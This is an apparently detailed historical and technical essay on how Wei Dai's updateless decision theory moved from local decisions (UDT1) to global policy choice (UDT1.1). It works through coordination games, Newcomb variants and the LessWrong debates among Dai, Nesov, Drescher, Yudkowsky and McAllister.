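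Another reply to Dai's 2023 list shows that what an agent should do can depend on when it learns which copy it is. In its example, a large population of UDT agents, 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red, meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each agent has known its color from the start and cares only about its own payoff. If a red agent predicts that the blue agents will cooperate, it defects, because defecting is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 and cooperating is worth 3. A blue agent that foresees this still cooperates, because cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and defecting along with all the other blue agents is worth 1. But if the agents learn their colors only later, they should judge the choice as they would have before learning them. Defection by the red agents lowers the average payoff, so both colors should cooperate.

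Two players who each count their own payoff can still be nearly the same program. Their code might be identical except that one values the red room and the other values the blue room. The 5/7 threshold applies to such players, and whether *p* exceeds it depends on how much of one program's reasoning also applies to the other.

Dai worried about this from the start. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he imagined Omega asking two people to design an AI each. The AIs will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer earns whatever their own AI scores. If the designers would defect in such a game themselves, it seems they should make their AIs defect, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. Dai disliked exceptions, so he tentatively proposed that the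 AI return whatever its creator would have entered for the input X in a giant table of optimal outputs, given enough time to write one. A reader named this "pass the buck" decision theory.

### Which computations count as S

An output of S has logical consequences for some programs that aren't exact copies of S, but Dai doesn't explain how to recognize those programs. In February 2010, Drescher argued that the way Dai wrote his world programs might be hiding this gap, in an exchange preserved in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*.

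In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, would take that box alone. Dai's world program used S, the agent's decision program, in two places, once inside Omega's prediction and once for the agent's actual choice. S takes one box when it sees the million, because the agent then gets $1,000,000. If S would take both, Omega would foresee this and leave the large box empty, and the agent would get $1,000.

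Drescher wrote a second version that kept S for the actual choice but put a fixed program, S1, inside the prediction. The contents of the box then depend on S1, not on what S returns. An agent that sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so S takes both.

The same substitution works in the two identical rooms. If S is in both, it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. If S is in one room and S1 is in the other, S gains by defecting whether S1 cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so S will defect if it counts only its own payoff.

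S and S1 might be the same program. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether S1 would have returned something else if S had. Drescher feared that UDT1 "may covertly beg the question" by starting from a world program that already contains the answer. He agreed that Dai had written the right program for this problem, but wanted to know what made it right.

Dai replied that S is a constant, the actual code of UDT1, rather than a variable that someone decides to use twice. A real AI would care about all possible world programs, not just one supplied by a human author, and would find the relevant ones by checking which call it with its current input. In a toy problem, that input includes Omega's explanation of the rules and the evidence for trusting it. Some other world programs will contain the same call, for example because a brain with exactly those memories forms by chance, but Dai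 presumed they have very little weight.

This explains how S can tell which problem it is in. It doesn't yet answer Drescher, because S1 is a constant too, and both versions of the program call S on that input.

Another participant argued that the world program is part of the problem statement, and that a problem is underspecified if two translations of it give different payouts for some possible behavior of the agent. Drescher answered that his program and Dai's have the same causal structure and give the same payout for whatever S actually returns. They differ only over what would happen if S returned something else. Working that out is the main job of a decision theory, so he thought the solution was underspecified, rather than the problem. The other participant objected that if S and S1 can differ, Drescher's version describes an Omega that simulates somebody else, and if they can't,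 it leaves the agent no decision to make.

Drescher was right about where the gap lies, but Dai's original definition makes it smaller than the exchange suggests. If S1 is the code of S under another name, the two are logically equivalent, so the output of S on X has consequences wherever S1 runs on X. A competent M would detect that the code is identical, and S would take one box in both versions. A supposition that changed the output in one place but not the other would no longer be about what the program returns on X. If S1 is instead an unrelated program that happens to give the same answer, Omega's success is a coincidence and S should take both boxes.

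Some programs only partly resemble S, such as a rough model of S or a program that reasons similarly about a slightly different problem. M can assign any probability to such a program's output matching S's, but Dai has no procedure for calculating that probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing it from 65% to 75% reverses the decision of a player that counts only its own payoff.

Drescher returned to the subject in April 2010, when he proposed the problem "Agent simulates predictor". The agent has so much computing power that it can run the predictor's entire program before it chooses. Once it knows the prediction, it may treat it as fixed and take both boxes. A predictor that expects this will leave the large box empty, so an agent with less computing power could do better. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier discussions of versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that raise the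 same difficulty.

One participant argued that the agent should take both boxes because such a predictor, like a rock, doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher granted that this was true in the sense of "depend" that UDT then used, but he did not think the theory's own definition was enough reason to accept the result. The participant replied that the arguments for that definition might be strong enough to settle this case too.

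## Why Wei Dai made the decision local

A UDT1 agent chooses one output for one input because Dai posed the problem that way. *Towards a New Decision Theory* opens with the question of what would follow if S, on input X, returned Y instead of Z. Answering it means comparing two outputs for a single input.

Dai could have asked what would follow if S were one function rather than another, which would have led directly to choosing among policies. He doesn't discuss that option in the post, so his reasons for leaving it out have to be found in his comments and later writing.

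### One rule for every kind of copy

Dai's question has a practical attraction: nobody has to decide in advance who counts as a copy. Suppose S returns strings of two bits and is comparing 10 with 01 on input X. The world program runs something related to S in four places:

| What the world program runs | Result if S returns 10 on X | Result if S returns 01 on X |
|---|---|---|
| S on X | 10 | 01 |
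| A different program, always equivalent to S, on X | 10 | 01 |
| A program that returns the first bit of S's answer to X | 1 | 0 |
| S on another input, X′ | M's estimate | M's estimate |

The first row could be a second room, the second a perfect predictor, and the third a rough forecaster. S can fill in all three rows by tracing the consequences of its output, without having to identify which program is "really" itself. A program that agrees with S on only some inputs also fits, as long as X is one of them. In the last row, the mathematical intuition, M, must estimate what S returns, and its estimate may differ between the two columns.

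Yudkowsky considered a stricter rule in the comments. He wanted a formal account of when an agent's decision correlates with that of a copy in a world that an ordinary Bayesian would have ruled out. The "obvious idea", he wrote, was to assume similarity only with computations that had received the same inputs. Under that rule, a copy that sees a red card wouldn't assume that a copy that sees a blue one decides similarly.

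In Dai's formula, M predicts entire execution histories. What S returns on X′ is part of those histories, so it can be among the logical consequences of returning Y on X. One sentence in his post sounds narrower, saying that the AI will look into the world program and find all the places where the program calls S with input X, but he had already defined logical consequences more broadly than that.

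### From the multiverse to logical consequences

Dai told Yudkowsky that the idea "fell out of Tegmark's multiverse". If all mathematical structures exist, he asked, what could consequences be except logical consequences? Presumably he meant that no choice can add or remove a structure, so an agent can only ask what follows from each possible choice. Yudkowsky had reached nearly the same idea through Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Dai had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely, and Yudkowsky's congratulations surprised him.

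Dai had a similar idea in 2001 and posted it to everything-list, a mailing list he had launched three years earlier. At the time he thought it "a really alien way of reasoning" that probably nobody would be able to practice. He said he didn't take it further because he was less interested in AI then and thought an AI ought to be able to come up with such ideas by itself. The 2001 message may be "no need for anthropic reasoning", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 15 February of that year. Dai also mentioned an early version of UDT from 2006, which could be "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", a message from March of that year whose title fits the multiverse idea.

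This history explains why Dai looked at logical consequences, but not why he looked at the consequences of one output at a time, since a whole function has logical consequences too.

Dai credits Nesov with the updateless solution to counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had described as a choice of policy. In Nesov's account, the agent maximizes expected utility only once, over all possible states of the world, and takes each later action from that solution. In a comment on Dai's post, Nesov again described the idea as ordinary expectation maximization applied to "a choice of strategy as a whole". Dai claimed credit only for understanding Nesov's solution and restating it more clearly, but in Dai's restatement the agent makes a new calculation for each input it receives.

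Dai doesn't give a reason for this change, but the comments suggest one. One participant, who had independently noticed the whole-strategy rule, objected that it assumed an optimizer with unlimited knowledge of logic. Nesov pointed out that an agent deciding what to do in one situation can't be sure what it will decide in the others, but needs that information to calculate expected utility. Another comment argued that uncertainty about one's own actions in other possible worlds is just like uncertainty about mathematics and needs no special treatment. Dai's algorithm fits this view, since M predicts S(X′) as it would any other mathematical fact.

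Dai may also have made the decision local to save computation, though this probably wasn't his main concern. He presented even the search through single outputs as a simplification, and he put no limit on how much work M could do. Still, a local decision requires far fewer comparisons. An input of only 20 bits can take 1,048,576 values, so if S has two possible outputs, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits, whereas a local decision compares two options. LessWrong's later page on updateless decision theory describes an agent that acts as though it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to consider everything beforehand.

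### What Dai had assumed

Dai gave his own account on 19 February 2010, at the start of the post that introduced UDT1.1. He wrote that when discussing sample problems, he had often described UDT1 as finding the function that best satisfies its preferences and then returning that function's output for the input it received. In his original description of the algorithm, however, the agent only looks for the best output for the input it received. He had implicitly assumed that optimizing the global strategy "would somehow fall out of" optimizing the local action, because UDT1 takes into account the logical correlations between different instances of itself.

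The two descriptions continued to confuse people for years. In March 2024, a reader of a series of posts on UDT thought that Dai's theory computed the globally best policy by definition. The writer replied that this was not in the 2009 post. Dai then quoted his 2010 explanation, and the reader accepted the correction.

His assumption holds in both of the worked examples in the 2009 post. In counterfactual mugging, the world program and Omega's forecast involve only one input, "heads". Choosing an output for "heads" is therefore the same as choosing a policy for everything that matters. The urn has many more inputs: the program can call S on 671 different lists of colors, from the empty list to lists of nine balls. But the average score is a sum with one term for each list:

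average score = Σ [*r*ₕ log₂ *q*ₕ + *w*ₕ log₂(1 − *q*ₕ)] / 252

Here *h* is a list of colors drawn so far, and *q*ₕ is the probability of red that S returns given *h*. Of the 252 possible color sequences, *r*ₕ start with *h* followed by red, and *w*ₕ start with *h* followed by white. Each *q*ₕ appears in only one term, so choosing the 671 values separately gives the same result as choosing the whole function at once.

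This helps make sense of Dai's suggestion that S could solve the urn problem by testing random functions, each a complete set of 671 predictions. He had specified a different procedure a few paragraphs earlier, but both have the same optimum in this problem.

He was thinking in whole policies in the comments too. When he proposed that an AI look up X in a giant table of optimal outputs, he was describing a policy, since the table has an entry for every input. He even suggested thinking of the ideal S as being that table, made by its creator with infinite time and computing power, with any actual S as an approximation. (The table would still reflect the creator's decision theory. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed causal decision theory, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.)

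The clearest example comes from the discussion of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post about a driver who can't tell two intersections apart. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 16 September 2009. A reader who couldn't see how Dai had reached his answer asked whether UDT always requires an agent to consider doing something with a certain probability. Dai said no, and explained that in his formulation the agent must "look at all possible input-output mappings" and choose the best one, which is the procedure he published as UDT1.1 about five months later.

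These remarks support the account he gave in 2010. If he believed the two procedures always gave the same answer, he had no reason to notice when he switched from one to the other. They also count against the idea that he made the decision local to reject policies.

### Nesov's distinction

In August 2009, soon after Dai's post, Nesov proposed separate names for the two kinds of choice. Yudkowsky had just outlined timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent decides as though it were setting the output of an abstract computation. Nesov wanted to keep "updateless" for theories in which an agent chooses a whole strategy, meaning a function from states of knowledge to actions. He said that a TDT agent chooses an action in each state of knowledge. But he thought that being updateless in his sense was a rather empty achievement. An agent that picks the best strategy at the outset will, almost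 by definition, never want to rewrite itself later, and this does little to explain how to find that strategy.

Going by the text of the 2009 algorithm, UDT1 is like TDT in that it chooses an action for the input it receives. It is updateless only in the sense that it keeps the original weights on the possible worlds.

Yudkowsky treated this as a strength. He replied that Dai's version was updateless and had no reason to rewrite itself, yet made the correct decision locally, without having to choose a strategy "once and for all time from a privileged vantage point." Like Dai, he assumed that the local decision would be the correct one.

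Nesov answered that he saw UDT as deciding locally too. Each local computation searches for the best global solution, given what the other local computations will decide. The computations can coordinate only through the algorithm they share and the logical dependencies between their states of knowledge.

He also noted that one of the computations might make a mistake that makes the best global solution impossible. The others should then predict the mistake, or at least notice it, and find the best solution that remains. Suppose two copies earn 10 if both print A, 6 if both print B and nothing if they print different letters. The best plan is for both to print A. But suppose the other copy will mistakenly print B with probability *e*, whatever this copy prints. Printing A then earns 10(1 − *e*) on average and printing B earns 6*e*, so this copy should switch to B if *e* is above 0.625. A copy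 that only looked up its part of the original plan would still print A and probably earn nothing. This is an argument for local decisions only if copies sometimes make mistakes and M can predict them.

Nesov thought it hardly mattered anymore that the local decisions belonged to one agent. He now saw the problem as how any set of agents, or even processes that aren't quite agents, can cooperate.

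Dai didn't understand how Nesov and Yudkowsky could talk so easily about agents using logical dependencies when nobody knew how to assign a probability to a simple unproven mathematical statement. To test the idea, he imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that reason in similar but not identical ways, where the second sees the first's move before choosing its own. If the second agent updated on that move, it would lose its correlation with the first, but a UDT agent doesn't update, so the correlation survives.

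Dai then gave the second player enough computing power to calculate the first player's move by simulating it. Once the second player knows that move, it has no uncertainty left and so sees no correlation between their choices, which leads it to defect. The first player expects this and defects too. Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection when it could reason about the first without simulating it. Dai replied that it has no choice, because M determines whether the simulation happens, and his theory doesn't optimize how M works. He also couldn't ban exact simulation, because it is clearly the right method in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

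By August 2009 Dai had found a case in which local decisions coordinate badly. He attributed the failure to the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty and added it to his "pile of unsolved problems". He didn't suggest that choosing one output at a time might be a separate problem.

### Whether a copy should treat the others as fixed

Dai explained in 2010 that he had expected the correlations between copies to produce the best strategy, which counts against reading UDT1 as telling each copy to treat the others as part of its environment. He gives no such instruction in *Towards a New Decision Theory* or in his replies beneath it. The 2024 series comes close to that reading when it compares UDT1 to a player who acts as if independent of what everyone else decides.

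In the 2009 thread, Dai did hold another player's choice fixed, but the players were strangers. He argued that an agent that always defects in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas would not turn itself into a TDT agent unless it could prove that it had done so, because cooperating gives a worse result than defecting, "holding the other player's choice constant". Yudkowsky objected that this was like holding the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's problem, and that it assumed the answer. Dai replied that Yudkowsky was applying TDT to an agent that had not yet adopted it, and that his own argument assumed a world where agents can't know or guess each other's source code.

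He used the same test elsewhere in the thread. He wrote that players whom nobody can simulate should defect when nobody is watching, because the other player's decision is then logically independent of theirs. Yudkowsky thought Dai was overlooking a dependence. To predict that any smart player would defect, Dai had to expect them all to reason similarly, and Yudkowsky counted that as a logical correlation. Dai eventually asked whether anyone could make sense of these problems without a formal theory of logical correlation.

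For very similar agents, Dai wanted S's prediction to change with the option it is considering, because S assumes in turn that each option is best and expects a similar agent to agree. He wrote that this assumption "pops off the stack" once the prediction is complete, and S calculates the option's utility only then. A reader asked why S would predict the consequences of an option it already "knows" to be best. Dai wondered whether the reader was anthropomorphizing the procedure, because he could find no step at which it would skip the prediction.

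With a red card in one room and a blue card in the other, a copy that reasons this way compares the outcome if both copies print "cooperate" with the outcome if both print "defect". These are two of the four possible policies, and the copy never chooses the other copy's output. With ten cards, it compares two policies out of 1,024. With *m* possible outputs, it compares the *m* policies that assign the same output to every input. Copies that decide separately in this way will find the best policy if it is one of those *m*. In the game that Dai published in February 2010, the best policy isn't one of them, because the two copies have to choose different outputs.

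## The coordination game that exposed the problem

In Dai's game, Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that it is number 1. It must choose option A or option B without talking to the other copy. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Dai published the game in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* and called it "an apparent counter-example" to his assumption that local decisions would add up to the best overall strategy.

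This game is easy for anyone who can plan ahead. Two of the four possible policies always succeed, those in which one copy takes A and the other takes B. Unlike the two copies at the narrow door, these copies receive different inputs, so if UDT1 still earns nothing, the problem is how it chooses.

The world program calls S twice, once on the input 1 and once on the input 2, and it can run in four ways:

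| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | 0 |
| A | B | $10 | 20 |
| B | A | $10 | 20 |
| B | B | $0 | 0 |

The agent's utility is the total money both copies receive. Counting only one copy's money would halve every figure without changing their ranking, so Schwarz's remedy of making the players care about each other would change nothing. There is also no coin toss, and the agent knows which world it is in. The only thing copy 1 doesn't know is a mathematical fact, the value of S(2), which M has to estimate.

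### Copy 1's reasoning

Copy 1 has to work out what follows from S(1) = A. Suppose first that it implies S(2) = A. Choosing A then earns nothing. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so choosing B also earns nothing.

Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. Then choosing A earns 20. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so choosing B also earns 20.

| What copy 1 supposes | Value of A | Value of B |
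|---|---|---|
| The other copy makes the same choice | 0 | 0 |
| The other copy makes the opposite choice | 20 | 20 |

The options tie under both suppositions. The step "by symmetry" relies on the fact that swapping A and B throughout the rules leaves the game unchanged. Any reason to think that A here goes with B there is also, with the letters swapped, a reason to think that B here goes with A there. When Nesov challenged this step, Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

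Suppose S breaks ties in expected utility by taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Copy 1 then chooses A. Copy 2 reaches the same tie by the same reasoning and applies the same rule, so it chooses A too, and they get nothing.

This outcome also shows that the second supposition was false. S(1) and S(2) are both A, so S(1) = A did not imply S(2) = B, and a copy that expected 20 receives 0. The first supposition was true, but it did not help the copy choose because it made both options look equally worthless.

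*Functional Side Effects*, a post that on the whole prefers UDT1 to its successor, says the problem arises because whatever leads S to return A on input 1 also leads it to return A on input 2. This shared reasoning helps the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Dai's game they need to choose differently, and the more alike their reasoning is, the less likely they are to do so.

A different tie-break could let the copies coordinate. If S took the first option when its number was odd and the last when it was even, copy 1 would choose A, copy 2 would choose B, and they would earn 20. But the coordination would come entirely from the tie-break, not from the calculation of expected utility. The programmer would have written a small policy into the program without knowing which games it would be used in. The rule fails if Omega numbers the copies 1 and 3. It also fails in the mirror image of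 Dai's game, where the copies are paid for choosing the same letter. If M predicted that the copies would match, the options would tie there too, and the alphabetical rule would win the money that the odd-and-even rule loses.

In any such game, each copy could break the tie by tossing a fair coin, but the two coins would land differently only half the time. The copies would average a total of 10, when they could have had 20 for certain.

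### The same argument with probabilities

M gives probabilities, and the reasoning so far has used only certainties. Perhaps a little uncertainty would break the tie.

Suppose copy 1 assigns probability *q* to the other copy choosing A, whatever copy 1 does. Choosing A then has an expected payoff of 20(1 − *q*), and choosing B has an expected payoff of 20*q*. Copy 1 should choose B if *q* is above one half and A if *q* is below one half. If *q* is exactly one half, the options tie again.

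If *q* is 0.51, B is worth 10.2 and A is worth 9.8, so copy 1 chooses B. But if copy 2 also gives its counterpart a 51% chance of choosing A, it chooses B too. They then get nothing, even though each thought it was more likely than not to succeed.

Better foresight doesn't help if both copies apply it in the same way. Suppose each realises that the other will choose B, and lowers *q* to 0. A is now the better choice for both, so *q* should have been 1. But if *q* is 1, B is the better choice for both. As long as the copies share one value of *q*, any value except one half leads both to a choice that contradicts it, and at one half A and B are tied.

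The prediction may also depend on the option under consideration. Let *a* be the chance that the other copy chooses A if this one does, and *b* the chance that it chooses A if this one chooses B. Then

value of A = 20(1 − *a*)

value of B = 20*b*

and A is better whenever *a* + *b* is less than 1. This covers every belief that a copy could have about the other, including both of the suppositions that led to ties, where *a* and *b* are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

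The formula separates two symmetries that are easy to confuse. If M treats the letters alike, the chance of a match is the same for both options, so *a* equals 1 − *b* and the options tie. If M treats the numbers alike, both copies have the same *a* and *b*, so they rank the options in the same way. If only the first symmetry is broken, as when *q* is 0.51, the options no longer tie, but both copies choose the same one and fail. To succeed without a tie-break, the copies need both symmetries to be broken, with *a* + *b* below 1 for one copy and above 1 for the other.

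The difference between the copies' beliefs needn't be large. Suppose copy 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that copy 2 will choose A, while copy 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that copy 1 will. Copy 1 then expects 12 from A and 8 from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they collect the full 20. Beliefs of 49.9% and 50.1% would give the same result.

To hold such beliefs, M would need some reason to associate the number 1 with the letter A rather than B, and the rules of the game don't provide one. Dai saw no reason why UDT1 would assign different probabilities. Nesov thought the difference between the inputs might be enough to tilt M's calculations one way. Whether this defence works depends on what M turns out to be.

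Dai wrote that UDT1 "apparently" couldn't solve the game, which was probably as much as he could claim given how little anyone had specified about M. He later said the point of his post was that logical correlation seems too weak to let even two agents with the same preferences solve coordination problems in general, if each explicitly optimizes only its own action.

### Payoffs that tell the copies apart

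A participant in a later discussion argued that the problem doesn't depend on ties. In his variant, both copies prefer one of the successful outcomes to the other. For example, they might earn a total of 20 if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but only 12 if they choose the reverse. This leaves a single best policy, but he thought UDT1 still couldn't find it.

He had in mind a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. Copy 1 would look for a proof that choosing A leads to a particular utility. But the utility also depends on S(2), and there is no obvious way to prove anything about S(2) from an assumption about S(1), so copy 1 finds no such proof.

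The variant is easier than the original if the copies reason with probabilities. If each copy gives the other an even chance of choosing A, then copy 1 values A at 10 and B at 6, while copy 2 values B at 10 and A at 6. Both choose correctly, because the payoffs now depend on the copies' numbers and the same belief leads them to different choices. They choose correctly whenever their shared estimate is between 3/8 and 5/8. At 0.7, copy 1 values A at 6 and B at 8.4, so it chooses B, and so does copy 2.

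His objection therefore holds for a UDT1 that relies on proofs, but only partly for Dai's version, which relies on M. The original game is an especially hard test for Dai's version because neither the rules nor the payoffs favor one successful policy over the other.

### Agreeing on the smaller prize

UDT1 can also fail when the copies should make the same choice and there is no symmetry to break. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices match, the agent gets the sum it chose; otherwise it gets nothing. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

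Suppose that the coin lands heads, and that the agent gives itself a chance *r* of choosing $10 on tails, whatever it chooses now. Its choice on heads affects both worlds, because in the tails world the experimenter simulates it. Each world has a weight of one half, so

value of $10 = ½ × 10*r* + ½ × 10*r* = 10*r*

value of $20 = ½ × 20(1 − *r*) + ½ × 20(1 − *r*) = 20(1 − *r*)

The agent takes $10 if *r* is above 2/3. When *r* is 60%, taking $10 has an expected value of $6 and taking $20 has an expected value of $8. When *r* is 70%, the expected values are $7 and $6, so the agent takes $10. If it has the same belief about heads when it sees tails, it takes $10 then too. It therefore earns $10 however the coin lands, when it could have earned $20.

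Demski and colleagues use a version in which a single agent chooses twice. The agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. The prizes are in the same ratio as before, so the threshold is again 2/3. An agent that is more than 2/3 confident that it chose red the first time will choose red again.

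Demski and colleagues treat the problems that Dai found as failures of self-coordination, and they use the button game as their example. The button game goes wrong in a different way from Dai's A/B game. They point out that UDT1 would press green every time if the agent had the same observations on both turns, whereas Dai's game would be impossible to win with identical inputs. The copies in Dai's game need their different inputs but can't use them. In the button game, the difference only lets the agent doubt itself.

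The agent's beliefs also differ between the two failures. Two copies that both expect $10 will both take $10, and their expectation will turn out to be right. Neither could have done better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*. When both copies choose A in Dai's game, the outcome isn't an equilibrium, because either copy could have earned the money by switching.

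Logical correlation can lead the agent to choose $20 over $10. Suppose M assigns probability *k* to the other copy making the same choice as this one, and probability 1 − *k* to it taking $10 regardless. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of $10, and choosing $20 has an expected value of $20*k*, so the agent takes $20 as long as *k* is above one half.

The same correlation does not help a copy choose in the A/B game. If the other copy matches this one with probability *k* and otherwise chooses A with probability *q*, then A is worth 20(1 − *k*)(1 − *q*) and B is worth 20(1 − *k*)*q*. Raising *k* shrinks both values in the same proportion, so it never changes which is larger.

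So an agent that settles for $10 probably has a poor M. The choice on heads is the same problem as the choice on tails with the coin's faces swapped, and an M that accounted for this would give *k* a high value. In the A/B game, accounting for the same kind of similarity would only make copy 1 surer that it would fail. Dai's game is therefore stronger evidence against local decisions, even though an agent that takes $10 is easier to picture.

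Both games also give an agent using Dai's theory a reason to rewrite itself, though Yudkowsky had admired the theory for giving agents no such reason. Before Omega makes the copies, an agent that expects UDT1 to earn nothing would gain 20 by adding a line to its code that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Demski and colleagues likewise conclude that coordination problems in general give an agent running UDT1 an incentive to modify itself toward UDT1.1.

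## Whether better reasoning about consequences can repair local decisions

Dai's argument that UDT1 fails the A/B game assumes that UDT1's mathematical intuition, M, has no reason to treat copy 1 and copy 2 differently. The algorithm doesn't require this, as McAllister pointed out later in 2010 in a comment thread with Nesov and Dai. He argued that some UDT1 agents win the game, so winning doesn't require moving to UDT1.1.

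### McAllister's table

The game has four possible histories: AA, AB, BA and BB, with copy 1's letter first. Only AB and BA earn the 20. M gives a probability for each combination of input, output and history, so with two inputs and two outputs it needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 probabilities.

Eight of the sixteen probabilities are zero by definition. If copy 1 chooses A, for example, the outcome can't be BA or BB. The other eight form four pairs, and each pair must sum to one, because McAllister requires M to give a full probability distribution for every input and output. That leaves four numbers to settle, one for each copy and each letter it might choose. Each is the chance that the other copy chooses A.

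McAllister filled in the table like this:

| Copy and its choice | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 2 chooses A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 chooses B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does. It therefore values A at 20 and B at 0, and chooses A. Copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, so it values A at 0 and B at 20, and chooses B. Each copy's belief about the other's choice is correct, and they win.

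Nesov called this cheating because, in his view, McAllister had picked the strategies he wanted and then written down probabilities that would produce them. Anyone could use the same trick to "prove" that a UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. For instance, if each copy is certain that the other will choose B, both choose A and get nothing.

### Three conditions on the beliefs

McAllister answered that he had only claimed that winning agents exist. He then tried to reach his table from general conditions that don't mention which outcome is best:

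- Certainty: every probability in the table is 0 or 1.
- Accuracy: a copy that expects a certain utility from its choice really gets it.
- Counterfactual accuracy: if someone forced one copy to print the other letter and left the other copy alone, the game would run as the first copy had predicted for that letter.

Certainty leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. McAllister checked them by cases and found that each either wins the game or breaks a condition.

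His original table is one of the two that meet the conditions. If copy 1 is certain that A leads to AB and that B leads to BB, it will choose A. The outcome will then be AA if copy 2 chooses A and AB if copy 2 chooses B, so the conditions determine copy 2's rows, and copy 2 chooses B. The other table is the mirror image, in which copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A.

Now suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose the opposite letter, whichever letter copy 1 chooses. Both options are worth 20 to copy 1, and it breaks the tie by choosing A. Copy 2's rows are the same as before, so copy 2 chooses B and they earn the full 20. McAllister rejects this table even though it wins, because copy 1's prediction about B is wrong. Copy 1 expected choosing B to lead to BA, but copy 2 was going to choose B regardless, so the result would have been BB and no money.

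Both of Dai's original suppositions also fail these conditions if the copies break ties alphabetically, because both copies then print A. Copies that are certain they will differ violate accuracy, because they expect 20 and get 0. Copies that are certain they will match correctly expect 0, so they violate only counterfactual accuracy. Copy 1 thinks that printing B would also have earned 0, but it would have earned 20, because copy 2 would still have printed A.

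The result therefore depends mostly on counterfactual accuracy, a condition with a serious drawback. It makes each copy hold the other's output fixed while comparing its own options, as a causal decision theorist would, so logical correlation between copies with different inputs has no influence on the choice. Two nearly identical programs that each counted only their own payoff would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however closely their reasoning matched. McAllister suspected that other problems would need "something far more subtle".

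The conditions also allow some beliefs that lead to poor outcomes. In the coin game with prizes of $10 and $20, an agent that is certain it would take $10 if the coin had landed the other way meets all three conditions and earns half of what it could have. In effect, the conditions allow any Nash equilibrium, and in the A/B game every pure-strategy equilibrium happens to be a best outcome.

### Who chooses the beliefs

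Nesov wanted to know which of the two surviving tables the agent would have. He thought that if neither was better, M should be uncertain between them. Certainty would mean that M had deduced how the game would run, and he couldn't see how it could do that from the rules.

McAllister left the choice of table to whoever builds the agent. The builder can't finish the agent without some way to settle on one table, such as alphabetical order, and any builder who adds that to the three conditions will write an agent that wins.

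Breaking ties alphabetically works when the builder does it, although it failed when the copies did it themselves. The builder chooses between whole tables, and the chosen table gives each copy different advice. But the builder has then already made the joint decision, and the copies' local calculations only carry it out, so Nesov's complaint seems right on this point.

Nesov replied that the builder can't fill in the table, because the builder only chooses M, a general algorithm that computes the probabilities. M's estimates change as more computation improves its analysis of the problem. Any criteria for a good M therefore have to apply to every game.

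McAllister restated the objection to check his understanding. He took it to be that the nature of mathematical inference with limited computing power determines the probabilities for each game, which leaves no room for an arbitrary tie-break. He also understood it to mean that he hadn't made progress on the real question unless he could explain why such inference must yield certainty in this game. Nesov replied "more or less", but saw no point in looking for one uniquely correct M.

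McAllister asked whether a full solution would be a formal decision theory that would lead anyone who followed it to write a correct UDT1 agent. Nesov first said "not quite", because he regarded UDT as a scientific problem, not an engineering one. He argued that people can build bad UDT1 agents because nobody yet understands what M is supposed to be. He then accepted a version of McAllister's formulation. He expected that later theories would not be formal extensions of UDT1 but might still help people build good UDT1 agents.

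McAllister had shown that the formalism permits winners, which is more than Dai's post suggests. He hadn't shown that good reasoning would produce one.

Schwarz later pointed to the same gap in functional decision theory. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition when the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which might be true. This would avoid the impossibility, but it wouldn't help copy 1 much, because agents who choose A when they are number 1 could choose either letter when they are number 2.

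### How large a difference M would need

Nesov did think that M might know something that would "tilt the balance" slightly, and that this might be enough. He objected to Dai's appeal to symmetry because S(1) has only one actual value. If that value is A, the statement "S(1) = B" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. So even if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, it doesn't follow that S(1) = B implies S(2) = A in any useful sense. What M can prove about either input in limited time may also depend on the details of M's implementation.

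A small tilt can indeed be enough. Suppose M has a single probability distribution over the four histories, and each copy conditions it on its own choice. Write P(AB) for the probability that the game runs as AB, and so on. Then

copy 1's value of A = 20 P(AB) / [P(AA) + P(AB)]

copy 1's value of B = 20 P(BA) / [P(BA) + P(BB)]

and copy 2's values are

value of A = 20 P(BA) / [P(AA) + P(BA)]

value of B = 20 P(AB) / [P(AB) + P(BB)].

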